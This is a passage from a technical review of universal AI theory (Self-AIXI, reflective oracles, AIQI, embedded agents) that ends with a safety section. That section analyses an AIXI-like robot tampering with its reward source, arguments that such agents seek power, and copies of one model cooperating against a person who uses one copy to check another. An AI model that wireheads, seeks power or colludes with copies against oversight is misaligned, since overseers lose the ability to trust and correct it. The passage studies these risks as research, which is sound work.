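The condition on rare actions, which Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy", is the one Lemma 15 uses:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)\,\Delta(hae)\Big]\le(1+\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(hae)\big],\qquad 1+\alpha<\frac1\gamma$$

The left side uses the action with the worst shortfall, while the right side uses the actions the agent takes. If the agent almost never takes some action, the shortfall after it hardly affects the right side but can count in full on the left. ζ also has little evidence about what the agent would do after that action, so its errors can persist. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except for some exotic classes of environments. Wyeth objects that it "essentially assumes the conclusion." That seems right, because whenever the right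 side goes to zero, the condition forces the left side to zero.

The condition can fail even if the class contains the agent's own policy. In the two-step example, L gives a reward of 0.4 and R followed by R gives 1, but the agent valued R at 0.30 because it doubted that it would play R again. Suppose both of the original policies open with R half the time, and add a third policy, the agent's own, which opens with L but would play R again if it ever opened with R. As the agent keeps playing L, ζ becomes nearly certain of the third policy and predicts the agent almost perfectly. But when the agent evaluates R, it conditions on having opened with R. This rules out the third policy, which never opens with R, and leaves the original two at their old relative weights. R is still worth 0.30, so the agent plays L forever. Within a round, the shortfall of ζ is 0.70 after R and zero after L, so no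 α can satisfy the condition. The environment is trivial and fully known, so the failure comes from the policy class alone. This class is tiny and artificial, though, and Self-AIXI may still converge with a large, natural one.

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with a clearer one, under which the agent starts out almost certain of both the true environment and its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it does not take. Planning further ahead would also help, since discounting reduces the weight of rewards beyond the plan, but Self-AIXI is meant to avoid such planning.

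### How reflective oracles supply a policy class

The class of all computable policies is an obvious candidate, but a universal mixture over it is not computable, so an agent using that mixture may not belong to the class. Adding an ordinary oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can, does not solve the problem. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that programs with such an oracle cannot compute the best predictor for those programs, and that a stronger oracle leads to the same difficulty.

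Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano introduced a different kind of oracle in 2015, and Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied it to the grain of truth problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. It works as follows for programs that output 0 or 1:

1. A query names a program that can flip coins, an input, and a threshold $p$. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with probability above $p$.
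2. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.
3. Some programs may run for ever. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never stops, the oracle treats its probability of 1 as some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5.
4. A program can find that number by repeatedly halving the range. Twenty queries narrow it to about one part in a million, without running the program in question.

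The random answers prevent a contradiction. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be false. If the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the threshold at which the rules allow a random answer.

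An agent can use the same device to choose between actions. Suppose R has value 0.56 and L has value 0.40. Wyeth and colleagues build a program that outputs R with probability ½(0.56 − 0.40 + 1) = 0.58, and ask the oracle whether this probability is above one half. It is, so the agent takes R. If the values are exactly equal, the oracle picks an action at random. This step needs the oracle because estimating the values ever more precisely would never settle a tie. With more than two actions, the agent compares each in turn with the best so far.

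Wyeth and colleagues let $\mathcal P$ be the policies that programs with a given reflective oracle can compute. They construct a ζ that belongs to this class and gives weight to every policy in it. Self-AIXI needs only ζ, ξ and the comparison of actions, so its policy is in the class too. Theorem 30 proves this when an ordinary program can compute the predictions of ξ to any precision. The environment class therefore cannot consist of all environments that are computable in this way, because no program can list them all. Theorem 31 removes this restriction by having policies and environments share one oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also solves Self-AIXI's grain of truth problem with reflective oracles, and with a variant called reflective universal inductors.

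Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approach their answers, but there is no way to tell how close it is. No computer can run the resulting agent, but it is no further from being computable than several other universal agents. The construction does not address the sensible off-policy condition, which Wyeth and colleagues call slightly unnatural. They note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policy and environment classes.

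### What random exploration adds

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee drop the condition and change the agent. With probability 1−τ, their version of Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest Q-value, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. They prove that it is asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that in every environment of the class, the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value eventually shrinks to ε or less, with probability 1. A smaller τ allows a smaller ε. The result still needs a grain of truth, now for the exploring policy, and the oracle class can supply it.

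The proof starts from nearly the same inequality as Lemma 15. Write $\delta_\infty$ for the agent's full shortfall in the true environment ν, and $\delta_1$ for what it could gain by improving only its next action. Then

$$\delta_\infty(h)\le\delta_1(h)+\gamma\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid ha')\,\delta_\infty(ha'e)$$

where $a'$ is the action after which the agent's later behaviour loses the most. Catt and colleagues had to compare the shortfall after $a'$ with the shortfall after ordinary actions. Kim and Lee instead apply the inequality to its own right side, $L$ times over:

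$$\delta_\infty(h)\le\gamma^{L}+\sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\gamma^{l}\,\bar\delta_1(l)$$

Here $\bar\delta_1(l)$ is the average one-step gap after $l$ such actions. The first term is small if $L$ is large (for γ = 0.9, 44 steps bring it below 0.01). Only a finite number of one-step gaps remain, but they lie on a path the agent may rarely follow.

Exploration makes up for this. The agent takes each of the $|\mathcal A|$ available actions with probability at least τ/$|\mathcal A|$, so it takes any given run of $l+1$ actions with probability at least (τ/$|\mathcal A|$)$^{l+1}$. Its prediction error on a rare path is therefore at most its ordinary error multiplied by a large but fixed number. The ordinary error goes to zero, so the error on the rare path eventually becomes small too.

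Because of that multiplier, the theorem gives no useful convergence speed. With two actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and τ = 0.001 (the largest rate the proof allows for these values), the chain needs 38 steps, and the prediction error has to fall below about 10^−126 before the guarantee applies. The proof doesn't show when that happens. This is a worst case, and exploration can work much faster. In the two-step example with τ = 0.1, the agent opens with R in 5% of rounds and nearly always follows through, and one such round was enough to change its mind.

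Kim and Lee cite a 2011 result by Tor Lattimore and Hutter that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, achieves this form of optimality in general environments for any ε below 1/4. The exploring agent can therefore do better than AIXI in the long run. It also comes within ε of the best value in ξ, which is the quantity AIXI maximizes, so it approximately matches AIXI by that measure.

The drawback is that asymptotic optimality compares the agent only with the best it can still do from its current situation. Suppose one of two actions permanently destroys the agent. An agent with τ = 0.01 picks that action at random with probability 0.5% per step, so it has a 99.3% chance of destroying itself within 1,000 steps. After that, every policy has the same value, so the agent counts as optimal. Catt and colleagues had chosen a weaker kind of convergence partly for this reason, noting that agents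 with the stronger kinds of asymptotic optimality are certain to die.

### AIQI, a universal agent with no model of the world

Kim and Lee's main result concerns AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), which predicts its Q-values directly and so needs neither ζ nor ξ. Practical reinforcement learning is also often model-free, but all earlier agents with optimality proofs in general environments used a world model. According to Kim and Lee, the 2024 textbook was among several works that listed a model-free optimal agent as an open problem.

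AIQI predicts the return of each available action, which is the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, rounded down to one of $M$ levels. It takes the action with the highest expected return, except that it explores at rate τ. The agent learns an action's return only $H$ steps later, so AIQI keeps $N$ separate Bayesian predictors, with $N$ at least $H$, and uses them in rotation. With $N$ = 4, one predictor handles steps 1, 5, 9 and so on. By the time its turn comes again, the agent knows all the earlier returns that predictor needs.

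Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is asymptotically ε-optimal, both in each environment of the class and in ξ, if its predictors have a grain of truth, which here means that they give weight to the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own behaviour. Reflective oracles again provide suitable classes. For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the theorem requires returns over 66 steps, 1,000 levels and 104 predictors. If several AIQI agents play one another and each has a grain of truth, they converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than ε by changing only its own policy.

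However, AIQI is not self-optimizing, because it can learn bad values from another policy's behaviour. In a two-step version of Kim and Lee's counterexample, playing action 1 twice gives a reward of 1, opening with any other action gives 0.3, and opening with action 1 but then switching gives 0. Suppose AIQI learns from a policy that, after opening with action 1, plays it again only 15% of the time. AIQI then values opening with action 1 at 0.15 and avoids it, though it could play action 1 again itself. AIXI would plan both steps and get a reward of 1. Self-AIXI would make AIQI's mistake if ζ had learned from the same policy, which shows why Theorem 22 needs its extra assumption.

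In their comparison with MC-AIXI-CTW, Kim and Lee used context tree weighting for AIQI's predictors. The main settings were:

| Setting | Biased rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4×4 grid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps in each return ($H$), also the number of predictors ($N$) | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Levels of return ($M$) | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Context depth, both agents (bits) | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Simulations per move, MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |

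These settings probably exaggerate AIQI's lead in the three games. MC-AIXI-CTW learned for 5,000 steps. If its exploration rate shrank at every step, as the listed decay rates suggest, then by the end of that period it was still acting at random about 95% of the time in rock-paper-scissors and about 60% in the other two games. AIQI's rate fell at the same pace or faster, and its longer runs gave it far more time to use what it had learned.

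The optimality theorem does not cover the program tested in the experiments. The theorem requires $N$ to be larger than $H$, but the experiments did not meet this condition. Nobody has shown, either, that context tree weighting gives AIQI a grain of truth.

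## What universal AI research says about safety

Hutter and colleagues end the 2024 textbook with a chapter on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks) and one on the philosophy of AI. They close by discussing whether anyone can build superintelligent agents, whether someone inevitably will, and what the consequences might be. In a comment on *New intro textbook on AIXI*, a forum post announcing the book, a reader who has written with Hutter says the book also includes Laurent Orseau's work on agents that are part of their own environment.

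Hutter has also worked on safety with Tom Everitt and others. AIXI is useful here because its definition specifies exactly what the agent believes and what it maximises, so researchers can prove things about its incentives. In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter argue that the Legg-Hutter measure captures what matters for control, because a more intelligent agent has more control over whatever is relevant to its goals. AIXI, whose only goal is reward, has the highest score on that measure.

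### Wireheading and value learning

An agent wireheads when it takes control of its reward signal instead of doing the task the signal is supposed to measure. AIXI's definition doesn't rule this out, because reward arrives as part of the percept and AIXI values it regardless of its source.

Suppose a cleaning robot earns a reward of 0.6 per step for honest work. It could instead spend five steps without reward reaching the computer that sends its rewards, then set them to 1 forever. If each reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, tampering is equivalent to earning 0.9^5, or about 0.59, per step, so the robot keeps cleaning. If the factor is 0.99, tampering is equivalent to about 0.95 per step, and AIXI would tamper once it was confident enough that the plan would work. Daniel Dewey reached the same conclusion in 2011 for AIXI-like agents in general, according to a comment on *A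 Monte-Carlo approximation of AIXI can play Pac-Man and other simple games*.

*Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a remedy. In value reinforcement learning, the agent treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function $u$, which gives the true worth of each state of the world. It tries to reach states that are worth a lot, rather than to maximise reward.

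This change isn't enough. Suppose the agent thinks a certain state is worth either 1 or 0, with equal probability. If it goes there with an accurate sensor, it expects to learn which, so on average the state is worth 0.5. But if it first rigs the sensor to read 1, it can expect to end up convinced that the state is worth 1. An agent that scores plans by what it will believe afterwards would therefore rig the sensor.

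Everitt and Hutter therefore restrict the agent's actions. Let $B(r\mid s,a)$ be the agent's prediction of the reward it will see if action $a$ leads to state $s$, and let $C(r\mid s)$ be the prediction that follows from its beliefs about $u$ alone. The agent may take only actions for which the two agree. Rigging the sensor fails this test, since $B$ gives a reading of 1 for certain while $C$ gives it a probability of one half. For the actions that remain, Bayes' rule makes the agent's average belief after seeing the reward equal to its belief before:

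$$\sum_r B(r\mid s,a)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)=\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent can no longer gain by manipulating its own evidence, and the designers don't need to list which actions count as wireheading. But the test can block an action only if the agent predicts that it will corrupt the sensor. Even with an uncorrupted sensor, the agent can learn the wrong lesson if people reward the wrong things. Everitt and Hutter (2018) treat misspecified reward functions as a separate source of misalignment, alongside wireheading, delusion boxes (devices that feed an agent false observations) and situations unlike those the agent learned from. They suggest ways to remove each source.

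### Can inspecting the self-model make Self-AIXI safer?

Catt and colleagues claim that Self-AIXI has some favourable safety properties. One is that it rests on well-understood principles, Bayesian inference and the maximisation of expected reward, as does AIXI. The claimed advantage over AIXI is the separate self-model ζ, which people can analyse on its own. Catt and colleagues argue that an agent is easier to interpret and verify if it keeps its beliefs about the world separate from its beliefs about its own policy.

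An inspector could, for example, use ζ to estimate how likely the agent is to disable its off-switch after a given history. That would be useful, but ζ is least reliable in situations the agent has never met, which include many of the dangerous ones. In the two-step example, ζ gave a probability of 0.30 to a second R that the agent would certainly have chosen. The inspector would do better to calculate the Q-values for the situation, which requires the world model ξ as well as ζ.

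The separation is also incomplete. To predict Self-AIXI well, a policy in ζ has to reproduce how the agent evaluates its actions, which depends on ξ. A good self-model therefore contains much of the agent's knowledge of the world. If ζ is a mixture over all computable policies, that knowledge is spread over countless programs that nobody designed to be readable.

Catt and colleagues acknowledge that replacing ζ with a black-box predictor would remove both this advantage and the optimality guarantees. This is a major concession, because the large language models they hope to use are black-box predictors.

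Self-AIXI also shares AIXI's goal of maximizing expected reward in ξ. If it converges to AIXI, it should therefore acquire AIXI's incentives, including the incentive to wirehead. This is an inference from the definitions that Catt and colleagues do not draw. In the robot example with a factor of 0.99, honest cleaning falls about 0.35 short of the best available value, so an agent that comes within 0.1 of it cannot keep cleaning.

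Before it converges, Self-AIXI might not tamper because it assigns a low probability to carrying out all five steps. This is not a reliable safeguard, because the random exploration that *A Model-Free Universal AI* adds to guarantee near-optimal behaviour would eventually raise that probability.

### The argument that Self-AIXI seeks power

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that Self-AIXI seeks power partly because universal agents have an intrinsic drive towards empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next. This adds to the usual instrumental argument that agents seek power because resources and freedom from shutdown help them obtain almost any reward. Formally, empowerment is the largest possible mutual information between a sequence of actions and the resulting state. An agent that can reliably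 bring about any one of four distinguishable outcomes has 2 bits of empowerment, and an agent whose actions have no effect has none.

Their agent follows this rule:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})=\arg\max_a\Big\{Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)+\lambda\big[\ln\zeta(a\mid h_{<t})-\ln\pi^*(a\mid h_{<t})\big]\Big\}$$

The second term compares ζ with the optimal policy π*, and λ sets its strength. Hayashi and Takahashi describe it as an established part of Self-AIXI, but the original definition has no such term, and they say that setting λ to zero gives back the original agent. They write the gap between AIXI's objective and Self-AIXI's as λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between π* and ζ (a measure of how far apart two distributions are), and their convergence result is that this gap goes to zero. When λ = 0, the gap is zero whatever ζ does, so we can learn nothing about the original agent from the result.

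The modified agent needs to know π*, which is what it is supposed to be learning. Another problem is that λ is positive in the main text but negative in part of the appendix. If π* chooses R with probability 0.9 and ζ gives it 0.3, a positive λ lowers the score of R by 1.1λ and raises the score of L by 1.9λ. The term then pushes the agent away from the optimal policy, although Hayashi and Takahashi intend the opposite.

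Even with the sign corrected, the argument doesn't establish a drive for power. Variational empowerment, the quantity in the title, equals true empowerment minus the accumulated divergence between π* and ζ. Reducing the divergence raises variational empowerment toward true empowerment, but it doesn't move the agent to a state where true empowerment is higher. An agent in the locked cell could match π* perfectly and still have no empowerment. The paper also reports no experiments. These objections don't affect the instrumental argument, which applies to Self-AIXI wherever more control leads to more reward.

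### An agent outside its world

AIXI and its environment affect each other only through the actions AIXI sends and the percepts it receives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who doesn't expect the game to be running their own mind. A real AI system is an embedded agent. It runs on hardware that people can alter, copy or switch off, but AIXI has no way to represent a change to its own program.

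Critics have sometimes overstated this point. In a thought experiment by Nate Soares, a box allows each agent one prize, or all ten if the agent solves a hard computational problem. But the box destroys the prizes if it detects heat from the agent's computer. Soares argued that AIXI could never understand the danger. Wyeth replies that a practical approximation of AIXI that controlled its own computations would learn that some of them are followed by heat, just as it learns the effects of any other action. The problem is harder when the heat makes the agent depart from its plan.

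The most direct way to embed AIXI is to let it predict its actions and percepts as one sequence. Wyeth and Hutter call the result joint AIXI. It applies Solomonoff's universal mixture $\xi_U$ to the whole history, uses $\xi_U(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$ as its model of the world, and plans optimally in that model. Its own actions now change the weight it gives each hypothesis about the world.

Joint AIXI is harder to compute than its hypotheses, so its actions may follow no pattern that any of them can describe. Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can ruin its predictions even in a trivial environment, where the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's model assigns to the rewards so far falls to zero, whereas the probability under AIXI's own mixture never falls below that mixture's starting weight for this environment.

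The failure requires a very unusual sequence of actions. If the agent chose 1 every time, a short program could describe the whole history and joint AIXI would learn it. Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary picks the actions, and they don't know whether joint AIXI would ever pick such actions itself. Solomonoff's mixture leaves some probability unassigned because a program may stop producing output. They prove that rescaling the predictions to add up to 1 lets the model learn any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. Whether this extends to environments with chance events is an open problem.

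### Learning when not to trust oneself

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI gets around the difficulty by using a reflective oracle, which allows the agent's own policy to be among its hypotheses. Like joint AIXI it has a single mixture over actions and percepts, but like Self-AIXI it maximises over only the next action:

$$\pi_S(h_{<t})\in\arg\max_{a}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{\infty}\gamma_i r_i\;\Big|\;h_{<t}a\Big]$$

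In this formula, ξ is the joint mixture, which also predicts the agent's later actions. This helps when something interferes with those actions, such as a fault that sometimes replaces the chosen action with another. Wyeth argues that if every action keeps at least some fixed chance of occurring, and the environment, policy and fault are all computable with the oracle, the agent's estimates of its action values converge to the correct ones, including the fault's effects. The agent can then choose well in the situations where it still has control.

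A theorem was meant to show that this agent is near-optimal if it starts out almost certain of the true environment and its own policy, but Wyeth has since marked the theorem as broken. Without that theorem, there is no proof that an agent able to distrust itself will learn to trust itself when it should.

Wyeth finds that if a joint mixture and Self-AIXI's two separate mixtures use the same reflective oracle, each assigns every history at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns it. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. So the separation that Catt and colleagues value for safety is only an initial bias, which experience can override.

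As a next step, Wyeth suggests studying cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with two idealised agents of equal power. In this kind of learning, a machine learns what a person wants by working with them. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents reasoning about others no more intelligent than themselves. That leaves out people trying to oversee a system more intelligent than they are.

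### Copies that cooperate

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classes Self-AIXI as a decoupled agent because it models itself, but not as part of the environment. The alternative is an embedded agent, which keeps a weighted mixture ρ over universes. A universe λ is a rule that gives the probabilities of both the agent's actions and its percepts, and the agent uses both to update the weights. Its embedded best response is the policy with the highest value when percepts are drawn from $\rho(e_t\mid h_{<t}a_t)$. The mixture must give every history some probability, since otherwise the agent could not evaluate actions it was sure it would never take.

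A prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other player gets 0. The agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the other with probability 0.1.

| | Chance that the other player cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
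| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate mixtures (Self-AIXI) | 0.50 whatever the agent does | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| One mixture over universes | 0.82 if the agent cooperates, 0.18 if it defects | 0.49 | 0.34 |

With one mixture, choosing to cooperate is evidence that the agent is in the cooperative universe, so it cooperates.

A simplicity prior favours this kind of reasoning. If describing one agent takes 1,000 bits, describing two unrelated agents of that size takes about 2,000, while describing two copies of the same agent takes little more than 1,000. The paper proves that under a Solomonoff prior over universes, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

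The main theorem is that when such agents interact and each has a grain of truth, they converge to an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is close to the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. These beliefs can still be wrong about actions that no agent takes, and convergence to an equilibrium based on the true correlations needs further conditions. The paper also proves the existence of a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can reason about universes containing agents that use the same predictor.

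The paper presents this as a route to cooperation that classical game theory rules out, and it gives AI systems built from the same base model as a natural example of similar agents. This could help or harm safety. Copies that cooperate in a dilemma may also cooperate against a person who relies on one copy to check another. The paper doesn't mention this risk, but it follows from the same reasoning if the copies have a goal the person doesn't share.

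### What an upper bound can show about trained systems

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the end point of a scale of machine intelligence. Human-level AGI sits below artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years. AIXI lies beyond ASI, as a limit that computable systems can approach but never reach. It makes some limits on any intelligent system precise, such as the least data it can learn from on average.

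Genewein and colleagues warn against comparing AIXI with a trained language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its counterpart is the model's architecture together with its training procedure. Comparing it with the trained model would require giving AIXI the same training data first. Even then, a more specialised system might beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, because AIXI's optimality is an average over all computable environments. AIXI's optimality therefore doesn't limit how capable, or how dangerous, a system could become in one field.

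Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support for current methods. Training a large model to predict a lot of text can be seen as a limited approximation of universal prediction, and work such as Self-AIXI suggests that a predictor could do most of what AIXI uses planning to do. They call these arguments incomplete and inconclusive. Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and they compare it to thermodynamics, which doesn't specify how to build an engine.

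AIXI's goal is part of its definition, whereas a trained system's goals depend on what it learned. Results about AIXI's incentives apply to a trained system only as far as that system plans well and tries to maximise its reward signal. If engineers train the cleaning robot with rewards for clean floors, it might come to care about clean floors and ignore the computer that sends its rewards, or it might come to care about the rewards and head for the computer once it knows how to get there. AIXI is a good guide to the second robot, but the theory does not predict which robot the training will produce.
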